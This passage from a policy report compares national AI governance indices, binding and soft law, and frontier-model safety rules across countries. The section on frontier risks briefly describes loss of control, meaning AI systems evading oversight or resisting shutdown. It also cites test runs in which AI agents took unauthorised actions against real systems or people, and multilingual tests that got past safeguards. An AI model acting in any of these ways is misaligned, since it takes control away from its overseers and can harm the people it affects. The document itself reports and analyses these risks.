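As a statistical check, the ranking was recalculated in dozens of ways, with different weights, scales and methods of averaging. Adams and colleagues publish a range of ranks for each country from the variants closest to their own method. Norway ranks first throughout its range. The Netherlands ranges from fifth to 13th, China from 40th to 72nd and South Africa from 48th to 79th. For two countries in the middle of the table, rank is therefore weak evidence of which one protects people better.

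These ranges understate the uncertainty. They leave out the geometric averages, which changed the ranking most because they penalise the many countries with a zero somewhere in their record. The check also used the same misuse multipliers in every variant, so the best rank in the Dutch range is fifth, although the Netherlands would be first without its multiplier.

### North, South and income groups

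Differences between large groups of countries are more reliable than the ranks of individual countries. Adams and colleagues report large gaps between the Global North and the Global South.

| Measure | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55 | 27 |
| Topics with a framework, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Topics with a framework, 2026 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of cases that are non-binding | 42% | 78% |
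| Share of cases with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |
| Gains in enforceability since the first edition | 67 | 9 |

A "case" here is one topic in one country with an active framework. A single broad law can produce ten or more cases, so the percentages are not shares of documents. Comparisons between editions cover 130 countries and only the 14 topics that appear in comparable form in both, because the scoring method changed too much to compare total scores.

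The gap in coverage shrank in relative terms but grew in absolute terms. The average number of topics with a framework per country rose by 83% in the South and 35% in the North, so the ratio of the North's average to the South's fell from 3.3 to 2.4. But the average country added 2.9 topics in the North and 2.1 in the South, so the difference grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

Averages by World Bank income group follow the same pattern. They are approximate because a few countries are close to an income threshold or changed group in 2026.

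| Income group | Countries | Average score | AI policy | Enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 52 | 47 | 75 |
| Upper-middle | 35 | 32 | 22 | 57 |
| Lower-middle | 37 | 27 | 19 | 47 |
| Low | 18 | 15 | 7 | 34 |

High-income countries score more than six times as high as low-income countries on AI policy, but only about twice as high on enabling conditions. Total scores understate the difference in AI policy because about two thirds of the low-income group's average score comes from enabling conditions.

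The gap between upper-middle-income and high-income countries is 20 points, compared with only five between the two middle-income groups. All 20 EU members in the index are high-income countries and score at least 48. Kuwait, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda are also high-income, but all three score below 25.

### Binding law and soft law

The share of topics that binding and non-binding frameworks cover varies greatly by region:

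| Region | Binding | Non-binding | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| Europe | 46% | 26% | 29% |
| South and Central America | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Asia and Oceania | 8% | 32% | 59% |
| Africa | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| Middle East | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Caribbean | 2% | 10% | 88% |

Middle Eastern governments have frameworks on about half of the topics, more than governments in South and Central America, but almost all of these frameworks are soft law. In Africa and the Caribbean, the main problem is that most topics have no framework. Northern America has only two countries, and some of its binding rules apply only to government. For example, Canada's directive on automated decisions binds federal departments but not companies.

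Soft law is spreading fastest in countries new to AI policy. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also finds that the number of national AI strategies is growing fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years earlier. Adams and colleagues accept that soft law can set priorities and prepare the way for legislation, but they object that it gives people no rights and puts no duties on companies or ministries. Some countries in the South do have binding rules, such as Peru's decree.

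*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the publisher's launch statement on Zawya, describes a widening divide between countries with enforceable rules and those that rely on voluntary ones. The evidence supports this, as 67 of the 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition were in the North.

However, the EU AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains. Without those, the North has 16 and the South has nine. The North still leads by a wide margin per country, since the index covers 37 countries in the North and 98 in the South, but these numbers are small. Outside the EU, few governments made new AI rules enforceable in this period.

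Researchers accepted EU laws as binding frameworks on ten of the 17 topics for every member state. These include all four topics under trust and safety and none under AI use in public service. The effect on scores is easy to see:

| Country | Trust and safety | AI use in public service |
|---|---|---|
| France | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| Lithuania | 75.4 | 28.3 |
| Slovakia | 70.0 | 27.4 |
| Croatia | 69.4 | 22.2 |

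All EU members score between 68 and 84 on trust and safety, but between 22 and 78 on public service, where they depend on national rules. The index counts EU law for each member, which makes sense as a measure of protection because that law applies in Croatia as well as in France. But the similar scores are not evidence that some twenty governments independently chose strict rules. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

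### Evidence that governments act

Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases across all countries. The implementation gap, the share of cases without such evidence, is 45% worldwide, 34% in the North and 55% in the South. Multiplying the implementation rates by the average number of topics with a framework gives about seven topics with evidence of implementation in a typical northern country and two in a typical southern one.

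Much of this action is modest. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 ran training courses or workshops to implement one. These may help officials understand a policy, but they don't give anyone the power to investigate a complaint or stop a harmful system. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body, 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation.

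The European figures may be too low, because researchers looked for implementation only at the national level. Work by EU institutions to enforce the AI Act would not count for any member state. In a foreword, Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, warns against reading low figures in poorer countries as a lack of ambition, and points to shortages of money, infrastructure and staff who can evaluate AI.

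Governments also regulate others more readily than themselves. The transparency of AI systems is the most common topic in the index, and about 58% of countries have a framework on it. Only 18% have a framework that requires the government to disclose its own algorithms, which makes this the least common topic. People who do not know that an algorithm helped decide their benefit claim are unlikely to challenge the decision.

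Some counts differ between parts of the report by Adams and colleagues. The summary lists 164 non-binding frameworks out of 215 recent ones, while the main text lists 150 out of 197, though both are 76%. The number of countries where civil society groups have a working role in AI governance is 36 in the summary and 40 in the main text, and the number with independent oversight bodies is either 28 or 29. The text refers to 21 EU countries, but the country table contains 20. These differences don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on exact counts.

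Press reports have added further errors. Financial Nigeria gives the growth in the South's coverage as 88% instead of 83%. It also names six African countries with above-average scores, but the country table has a seventh, Côte d'Ivoire.

### Safety rules and human harms

Safety and security is one of the fastest-growing topics. About 30 countries that had no framework on it in the first edition now have one. Europe accounts for ten of them, Africa for five and the Middle East for three. South and Central America has another six, as does the region of Asia and Oceania. Nine of the ten European countries gained theirs through the EU AI Act. Outside Europe, the new frameworks are in countries as different as China, Ethiopia and Nepal.

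Adams and colleagues argue that these frameworks treat safety mainly as a technical problem of making systems reliable and secure, while governments neglect surveillance, misinformation, violence and discrimination. Their main evidence is that only 49 countries have a framework on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, and only 29 of those show any implementation. They also cite the 35 governments with documented misuse.

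Coverage of other topics gives this argument mixed support.

| Topic | Countries with a framework | Countries with a government programme |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 53% | 34% |
| Human oversight | 53% | 26% |
| Safety and security | 51% | 36% |
| Redress and remedy | 43% | 24% |
| AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | 36% | 35% |
| Labour protections | 29% | 22% |

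Frameworks on discrimination and human oversight are slightly more common than those on safety and security. Fewer frameworks cover misinformation and violence, but almost as many governments run programmes on these issues as on technical safety. The argument is stronger for workers' rights and for redress after harm.

Technical safety also shows little sign of crowding out other concerns. In most regions, governments that write rules on either safety or misinformation tend to write them on both. Europe has high coverage of both topics (84% for safety and 75% for misinformation), and Africa has low coverage of both (21% and 8%). The Middle East best fits the crowding-out argument, with 70% and 20%.

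Technical testing can reveal unequal protection. In 2025 Singapore organised tests of AI systems in languages from across the Asia-Pacific region, and testers got past the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English. A model that seems safe to its English-speaking developers may therefore be less safe for users in Indonesia or Thailand, and a government without testers who speak the local languages may not discover this.

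The total score contains very little information about this kind of testing. Safety and security has a weight of 3%, as does the share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. If a government opened an institute to test advanced models, researchers could record it as one safety and security programme. This would add less than 0.3 points to the country's total, the same as a training course on AI safety, and nothing if the country already had three programmes on record.

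## Readiness for the risks of the most capable AI

Most AI rules deal with particular uses of AI, such as sorting benefit claims or reading medical scans, but frontier models pose risks that come from the model itself. One is loss of control, when an AI system evades oversight or resists correction or shutdown. Frontier models may also have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Criminals can also misuse them on a large scale for fraud, cyberattacks and fake recordings.

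The World Internet Conference judges that fraud, cyberattacks and false content already do substantial harm, while evidence of catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of models and from expert opinion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites worrying results from the UK's AI Security Institute, where AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 events across ten test runs.

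Training largely determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. A ministry could therefore have excellent rules for buying AI and still not know that the model behind a product can help design a pathogen. Equally, testing models for such abilities does not help someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit. In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stressed that risks also arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. Frontier readiness thus supplements general AI governance but cannot replace it.

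### Testing, verification, reporting and emergency response

Four instruments matter most for frontier risks. One is testing before release, in which specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous. The World Internet Conference recommends distinguishing what a model can do from the risk that remains with its safeguards on, because safeguards can fail or users can remove them. Test results are most useful if the developer or a regulator has decided in advance which results would delay a release.

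Independent verification means outsiders check a developer's claims. They can compare the developer's safety commitments with its records, or test how the model behaves. Researchers are also exploring technical checks, such as chips that can prove which software they are running.

Incident reporting helps organisations protect themselves from problems that others have discovered. It needs an official channel, a duty to use it, and an authority that acts on reports and passes them on. Good systems also cover near misses, in which someone could easily have been harmed but nobody was. Emergency response requires a plan that covers AI, officials with the power to suspend a system, and practice in restoring services afterwards.

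A country without a frontier developer can usually test a model before release only if a foreign company grants access. It has more control over emergency response. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued at a UN summit on AI safety there in November 2026 that buyers should be able to shut off the AI they purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A government could require this in its contracts without building a model or a laboratory.

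Someone must still notice the problem and respond, and poor countries have few people to do so. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. These are probably computer security teams, and they may lack experience with AI. There are several times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, but that explains only a small part of the 80-fold difference.

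The summit produced a political appeal but no binding agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to develop a common framework within a year that includes independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wants countries to be better able to test AI in their local contexts. Guterres has proposed a fund of about $3 billion for AI skills and infrastructure, but the closing declaration named no donors.

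### The World Internet Conference assessment

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference published the most detailed comparison of frontier readiness. It covers 24 countries and six dimensions, which are divided into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers answered the questions from public sources, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists. The assessment describes laws and institutions as of 31 August 2026 and counts government actions from January 2024 onwards.

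Each country receives one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The tiers depend on specific combinations of answers, not on a count or a weighted sum. For incident reporting, the conditions are:

| Tier | What the country must have |
|---|---|
| S | Everything in Tier A, a formal way to share incident information, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to publicly recorded incidents |
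| A | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of an authority receiving or handling a specific AI incident |
| B | A channel, a legal duty or a sharing arrangement; alternatively, published handling of an incident and an official response to recorded incidents |
| C | Published handling of an incident or an official response |
| D | None of these |

The World Internet Conference describes countries in Tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of assessments in those two tiers. Each assessment is one country's result on one indicator.

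| Dimension | Share in Tier S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and oversight for government's own use of AI (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Monitoring of risks (16) | Registration and auditing of AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Participation in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
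| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure by developers and others (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Governance of data, supply chains and open models (5) |

About 39% of the 528 assessments are in the top two tiers. The arrangements closest to frontier safety are less common than the broad institutional ones. Fewer than 40% of the countries have stable arrangements for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tests of whole systems. About 40% have them for independent verification and emergency response. Only a quarter have them for incident reporting, although that may be the cheapest of the four.

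Even the higher figures are weak evidence of control over frontier models. A country reaches Tier A on laws and policies if it has a binding rule on AI-generated content and a regulator has opened one investigation into an AI product. Neither has to concern a dangerous capability. A country can reach Tier A on independent verification with a voluntary certification scheme if the scheme publishes some findings.

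Much of the testing evidence may also come from companies. A country reaches Tier A if domestic institutions publish adversarial tests of specific models and results for whole systems or agents. Company documents are an accepted source, so a country with a large AI developer could score well without any public testing body. The score would fairly describe the expertise in the country, but the government might be unable to use that expertise.

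Several top tiers require a government to have acted. For Tier A on deployment controls, an authority must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. This prevents governments from earning credit for unused powers, but it also puts countries with few AI products at a disadvantage. They have fewer occasions to intervene and may have fewer officials to publish a record when they do.

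The World Internet Conference warns against treating the sample as a ranking of countries or applying its findings to countries outside the sample. For the same reason, it does not give any country an overall score. It also cautions that an arrangement may exist even if researchers found no evidence of it.

### Three countries for the poorer half of the world

The sample has 13 high-income countries and eight upper-middle-income ones: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam. Egypt, Ethiopia and India make up a single group for lower-middle-income and low-income countries.

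High-income countries are the best prepared overall, with stronger rules, research, testing and specialist bodies. The other two groups are well behind, at similar overall levels. Both do poorly on accountability, but upper-middle-income countries are also weak on international coordination, while the group of three is also weak on technical safety.

A similar overall level does not show that poor countries are keeping up with upper-middle-income ones. Egypt and India are lower-middle-income, so at most one country represents the low-income group. Adams and colleagues, by comparison, scored 55 low- and lower-middle-income countries on responsible AI.

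Small numbers also make the results unstable. Technical safety has four indicators, so the group of three has 12 assessments, and each one can change the group's share by 8.3 percentage points. If India moved from Tier B to Tier A on all four indicators, the share would rise by 33 points. The same improvement by one high-income country would raise that group's share by less than eight points.

The three countries are not typical either. India has a large software industry, and Egypt has a perfect score for policy capacity in the Oxford Insights index. The World Internet Conference also considered the availability of public information when it chose countries, which tends to exclude governments that publish little. Average readiness in the poorer half of the world is therefore probably lower than in these three. China may similarly raise the average for the upper-middle-income group, which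 has only eight members.

### Two earlier indices

The Global Index for AI Safety, from Beijing-AISI, scored 40 countries in February 2025. Its six pillars are the safety environment (cybersecurity and recorded incidents), national safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, research, international participation, and planning for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The United States scored highest (76.0), followed by the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7).

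Beijing-AISI concludes that developed countries are generally better prepared. The average scores support this, but the group medians are almost the same. The figures below use the World Bank income groups that applied when the index was published.

| Group | Countries | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 28 | 37.1 | 26.7 |
| Upper-middle- and lower-middle-income | 12 | 27.9 | 25.4 |

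A small group of leaders accounts for most of the difference between the averages. Twelve countries score above 40, and all of them except China are high-income. The other 28 score between 15.8 and 27.9, and 17 of these are also high-income, so most rich countries in this index score about as low as the middle-income countries other than China. Denmark, which comes second in the IMF's index of preparedness to adopt AI, ranks 37th here, below Mexico and Colombia.

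National safety institutions probably explain part of this pattern. Nine of the 40 countries had one by the index's count, and eight of them are the eight highest scorers. The ninth is Argentina, whose unit belongs to the security ministry and uses AI to investigate crime, so it is doubtful that it should count as an AI safety institution.

The pillar on existential risks is the one most closely related to loss of control over AI, and no government received any credit on it. The only points came from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave AI companies for their safety strategies. The highest grade was Anthropic's D+. Google DeepMind's D counted towards the United Kingdom's score, although its parent company is American. A country without a graded company could have earned points only through government planning, which makes up 60% of the pillar's score.

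The second index covers AI governance more broadly. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators in four pillars. Its average scores by income group are:

| Pillar | High-income | Upper-middle- and lower-middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
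| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

High-income countries score far higher on the index for developing AI and for having strategies, laws and other instruments. Middle-income countries score about the same on the governance environment, partly because they have fewer recorded AI incidents, and slightly better on effectiveness, partly because their people trust AI more. But fewer recorded incidents may reflect less use of AI or less press coverage, and public trust may be misplaced, so neither is good evidence of safety. The index has no low-income group.

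China ranked first and the United States second, the reverse of the year before. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American drop mainly to more lenient policy, including the repeal of a 2023 executive order on AI safety.

### The same authors behind all three

These three assessments are not independent. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and Beijing-AISI, signed the introduction to Beijing-AISI's index and is chief scientist of the AGILE Index, whose framework Beijing-AISI used. He also leads the World Internet Conference's safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge (China Daily, 2025). Six of the 11 members of the 2026 writing group, including Zeng, also co-wrote the AGILE Index. The programme's previous study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), drew on AGILE's analysis of incidents.

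A Chinese national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded the AGILE Index. Zeng also publicly supports Chinese policy and, in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (2026), credits China with three "unique institutional advantages" in AI governance. Contributors to the 2026 assessment include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which build AI systems in China, one of the countries assessed.

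None of this shows that the results are biased towards China. Beijing-AISI placed the United States and the United Kingdom above China, and the 2026 assessment has contributors from Britain, France, Brazil and Sri Lanka and publishes criteria that others can check. But assessments with authors in common tend to share definitions, sources and blind spots. If all three find that rich countries are better prepared, that is closer to one team's finding than to three independent ones.

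Schwab and colleagues, from the AI governance organisations Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Sixteen address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. However, only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority, and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find. This agrees with the World Internet Conference's finding that institutions are more developed than verification and accountability.

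### Binding duties on frontier developers

By December 2026, the EU, California, South Korea and China had binding safety duties in force that apply to developers of frontier models. New York had passed a law due to take effect in January 2027. The requirements differ greatly.

| Jurisdiction | World Bank income group | Start date | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High (all members) | August 2025 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models against theft and attack |
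| California | High (United States) | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents |
| New York | High (United States) | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents |
| South Korea | High | January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for managing them |
| China | Upper-middle | August 2023 | Complete a security assessment and register algorithms for public services that can influence opinion |

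The EU's AI Act has the broadest duties. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, including how to address the risks of losing control of a model and of a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Every provider of such a model in the EU market must follow the Act, but the code's detailed commitments apply only to companies that signed it.

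California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would come under the EU's presumption but not California's law. The law lets large developers choose their own safety tests, but they must publish their approach and follow it. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found several gaps in incident reporting under both this law and the EU's. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, and neither counts related incidents together when each is too small to report alone.

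New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's, but both are state laws and do not create a national safety regime. At the federal level, AI companies accepted a voluntary code of conduct on safety in September 2026, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

In the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU's law and South Korea's AI Basic Act require model developers across the economy to assess serious risks. The Korean law requires less than the EU's, because a developer can assess risks on paper without running specified tests. Schwab and colleagues found no binding requirement outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the law's early effect depends mostly on advice and voluntary compliance.

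China's rules are older and in one respect stricter, since some providers must go through an official process before offering a service to the public. But the 2023 measures on generative AI are mainly about illegal content, discrimination, personal data and intellectual property. They set no threshold for the most capable models and require no specific test for loss of control or help with weapons. China covers loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. China therefore belongs on the list if "safety duty" means any binding check on a frontier model, but not if it means only a check aimed at frontier risks. Under the narrower meaning, every jurisdiction on the list is high-income.

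Not all high-income countries impose such duties. The United Kingdom tests frontier models through a public institute but does not oblige developers to submit them, and Japan relies on guidance. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had bills before their legislatures that would make providers assess serious risks, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, and Schwab and colleagues count their proposals among the most demanding in the sample. South Africa had no qualifying measure because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

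## Which countries come top, and why the rankings disagree

Singapore comes first in the IMF's index of preparedness to adopt AI. The United States leads Oxford Insights' index of government readiness, and Norway leads the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores protection from harm. The table compares these countries with others that rank high in at least one index or have very different ranks across the indexes.

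| Country | IMF, 2023 data | Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | Responsible AI, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1st (0.80) | 7th (76.4) | 40th (45.2) |
| Denmark | 2nd (0.78) | 11th (74.7) | Not covered |
| United States | 3rd (0.77) | 1st (88.4) | 27th (53.3) |
| Estonia | 5th (0.76) | 21st (69.6) | 10th (64.9) |
| United Kingdom | 12th (0.73) | 3rd (77.7) | 7th (67.3) |
| China | 29th or 31st (0.64 or 0.63) | 8th (76.3) | 42nd (43.6) |
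| India | 65th or 72nd (0.49) | 27th (66.6) | 46th (41.8) |
| France | – | 2nd (80.8) | 4th (70.3) |
| Netherlands | – | 4th (77.2) | 5th (69.5) |
| Norway | – | 10th (74.8) | 1st (75.3) |
| Brazil | – | 22nd (69.5) | 11th (63.3) |
| Nigeria | – | 70th (50.8) | 38th (45.9) |
| Taiwan | Score withdrawn | 31st (64.8) | Not covered |

The ranks in the IMF column come from IndiaAI's article and *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a comparison of indices by an economist in Buenos Aires. Both rank countries by their IMF scores. A dash means that neither source gives the country's rank, though the IMF may still have scored it. The two sources disagree about China and India. For India, they report the same score but ranks seven places apart, probably because many countries tie when scores have only two decimals.

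The Oxford Insights figures come from the corrected table of January 2026. A country's rank depends partly on how many countries are scored, and Oxford Insights scores 195 while Adams and colleagues score 135.

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom are in the top ten of both the Oxford index and the Responsible AI index. The other five countries in the Oxford top ten (the United States, South Korea, Singapore, China and Australia) rank between 23rd and 42nd in the Responsible AI index.

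### Why Nigeria ranks above Singapore

Nigeria's position two places above Singapore on responsible AI is surprising, because Singapore has some of the world's best public services and digital networks. The scores break down as follows:

| Pillar | Weight | Nigeria | Singapore | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 60% | 51.18 | 36.76 | Nigeria +8.7 |
| Civil society engagement | 10% | 26.94 | 3.30 | Nigeria +2.4 |
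| Enabling conditions | 30% | 41.76 | 76.08 | Singapore +10.3 |
| Total | | 45.93 | 45.21 | Nigeria +0.7 |

Nigeria ranks above Singapore mainly because of its higher policy score. That lead is smaller than Singapore's lead on enabling conditions, but Nigeria also scores higher on civil society, which is enough to put it ahead. Singapore's civil society score is among the lowest of any rich country.

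The result is also fragile, because Singapore would draw level with Nigeria if the compilers moved 1.5 percentage points of weight from AI policy to enabling conditions. The two countries are best regarded as tied. Nigeria has more AI policy on record, while Singapore has stronger institutions to carry out its policy.

In the Oxford index, Iida and colleagues give Nigeria 78.1 for governance and Singapore 78.3. Singapore's total is still 25.6 points higher, and almost all of that lead comes from infrastructure, public sector adoption, the local AI industry and resilience. The two indexes therefore assess the countries' AI governance similarly. The countries are 63 places apart in the Oxford index and side by side in the other mainly because the indexes use different weights.

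### Other large shifts

The United States ranks first in the Oxford index but 27th in the Responsible AI index, partly because the latter gives no direct credit for the computing power and AI industry that put it first in the former. Documented government misuse of AI also lowers its Responsible AI score by 7%, but this explains only a small part of the difference, since it would still rank 22nd without that penalty. Adams and colleagues also assess only national or federal frameworks, so California's law on frontier models does not count, although Iida and colleagues list it among the main American developments of 2025.

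European Union membership has the opposite effect. Latvia ranks 51st in the Oxford index but ninth in the Responsible AI index, and Slovakia ranks 73rd and 32nd. Both countries have modest AI industries, and Slovakia scores only 19 out of 100 for policy capacity in the Oxford index. But both get credit in the Responsible AI index for the EU's binding rules.

India and Brazil are three points apart in the Oxford index, and India scores higher for policy capacity (96 against 88). But Brazil leads by more than 21 points on responsible AI, mostly because it scores 68.6 for AI policy and India scores 40.0. Policy capacity covers national vision, funding and foreign partners, and a government can have all of these but few rules on workers' rights, children or redress.

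Saudi Arabia shows how much a country's ranking can depend on how an index defines governance. Its governance score in the Oxford index is 93.2, less than a point below Norway's, but its AI policy score in the Responsible AI index is 29.8, against Norway's 71.2. It ranks 15th in the Oxford index and 67th in the Responsible AI index. The Oxford index (Iida and colleagues) counts soft law as well as legislation. The Responsible AI index (Adams and colleagues) covers more social topics and gives guidelines fewer points than laws, which lowers the scores of governments that rely on soft law, as most in the Middle East do.

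Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th in the Oxford index and 31st on responsible AI, a gap that weights and definitions cannot easily explain. Adams and colleagues give it a higher AI policy score than the United States, while Iida and colleagues give it scores of 16 for policy capacity and 31 for governance. The two teams did their research at about the same time, so one of them probably found or credited documents that the other did not. Such errors are hard to spot in a ranking and are most likely in countries whose laws few foreign researchers read.

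### Pakistan and the United States on trust and safety

In the Responsible AI index, Pakistan ranks 32nd on trust and safety with a score of 61.2, and the United States ranks 34th with 59.2. Nigeria, China and Kyrgyzstan also score higher than the United States.

Each of the dimension's four policy topics, which include redress and impact assessments, carries 15% of its score. A government programme earns two of the 22 points on a topic, so one programme is worth

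15 × 2/22 = 1.4 points

on the dimension. Pakistan leads by 1.9 points. Two more American programmes on record, such as a training course and a public inquiry, could reverse the order, provided they fell under topics on which the United States had fewer than three.

The comparison does show that Pakistan's government has put about as much on record about these four topics as the American federal government. That is an achievement for a lower-middle-income country, and it is evidence that rich countries are not the only ones writing AI safety policy.

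The index does not measure harm, so the score doesn't show that people in Pakistan are safer from AI. Pakistan's enabling conditions across the whole index are far weaker than those of the United States (43.0 against 73.0), so a Pakistani who suffers harm may find it harder to get a regulator or court to act. The score also doesn't show which country could detect a dangerous ability in a frontier model, which is a separate kind of readiness. On resilience, the Oxford pillar that includes monitoring of security risks, Pakistan scores 50 and the United States 78.

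### How closely seven indices agree

Levy Yeyati measured agreement across seven indices. Three are the ones in the table above, though Levy Yeyati used older editions of the Oxford and Responsible AI indices. The others are Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which emphasises investment, talent and commercial strength; Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which emphasises research and notable models; the Going Digital toolkit from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; and the AGILE Index of AI governance.

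The study is the source of a widely repeated claim that AI readiness indices agree only 33–47% on average. The two figures are averages of Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A value of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. The average across all pairs of the first five indices is 0.47, and it drops to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati adds the AGILE and Responsible AI indices.

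A correlation of 0.47 means that a straight-line relationship with one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another (0.47 squared), not that the two indices agree about 47% of countries. For a correlation of 0.33, the share is about 11%.

The averages also hide very different pairs:

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
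| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

The two indices most often quoted as measures of readiness agreed almost completely in the editions Levy Yeyati used. Tortoise and Stanford also agree closely with each other, but they reward research and industry, which large countries have a lot of. This is why India ranks fourth in Stanford's tool and 65th in the IMF index. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) similarly separates indices of AI development and adoption from indices of governance, ethics and democratic values, though a few cover both.

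The choice of countries probably explains some of the low correlations. Stanford's tool covers 36 countries, AGILE 40 and the OECD toolkit 44, mostly rich or large ones. Leaving out the poorest countries lowers the correlation, because different indices are more likely to rank Norway above Chad than to rank Norway above France.

The current Oxford and Responsible AI tables suggest that the two indices agree fairly well about the world as a whole but poorly about the leaders. In a sample of 14 countries, taking every tenth place in the Responsible AI ranking from Norway (1st) to Congo (131st), the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.75. Among the Responsible AI top ten, it is about 0.31. Both samples are small.

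Levy Yeyati reports that the Responsible AI index barely correlates with the others. This is hard to reconcile with his appendix, where the index's scores for government frameworks correlate at 0.76 with the Oxford governance scores and at 0.73 with the IMF's regulation pillar. The average correlation of 0.33 may therefore understate how much the indices agree about governance.

Levy Yeyati blames five problems for the disagreement:

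- Compilers define AI readiness differently.
- They measure what is easy to count, so they miss informal innovation and documents in languages other than English.
- Their data lag behind the technology, by different amounts.
- They apply one framework to countries with very different needs.
- Each index contains a political view of what a good AI future looks like, and governments then adjust their policies to it.

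Differing definitions fit the pattern of correlations best, but they do not explain all of the disagreement. Even when Levy Yeyati compared only the innovation and research scores across six indices, the average correlation was 0.58. Data and methods must account for some of the remaining disagreement. The last problem is more a reason to worry about the effects of rankings than an explanation of why they differ.

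The Inter-American Development Bank's version of the study, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), keeps both averages. According to Albayaydh and Flechais's critique of cybersecurity scores, *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), it also attributes some of the divergence to inequality within countries. Inequality is a weak explanation for the disagreement, since all seven indices score whole countries, but it is a good reason to doubt that any national score reflects individuals' circumstances. Albayaydh and Flechais give the example of a household in Amman. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker in the household may not know that the living-room camera streams to someone's phone, or where to complain about it.

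### What stays the same whichever index is used

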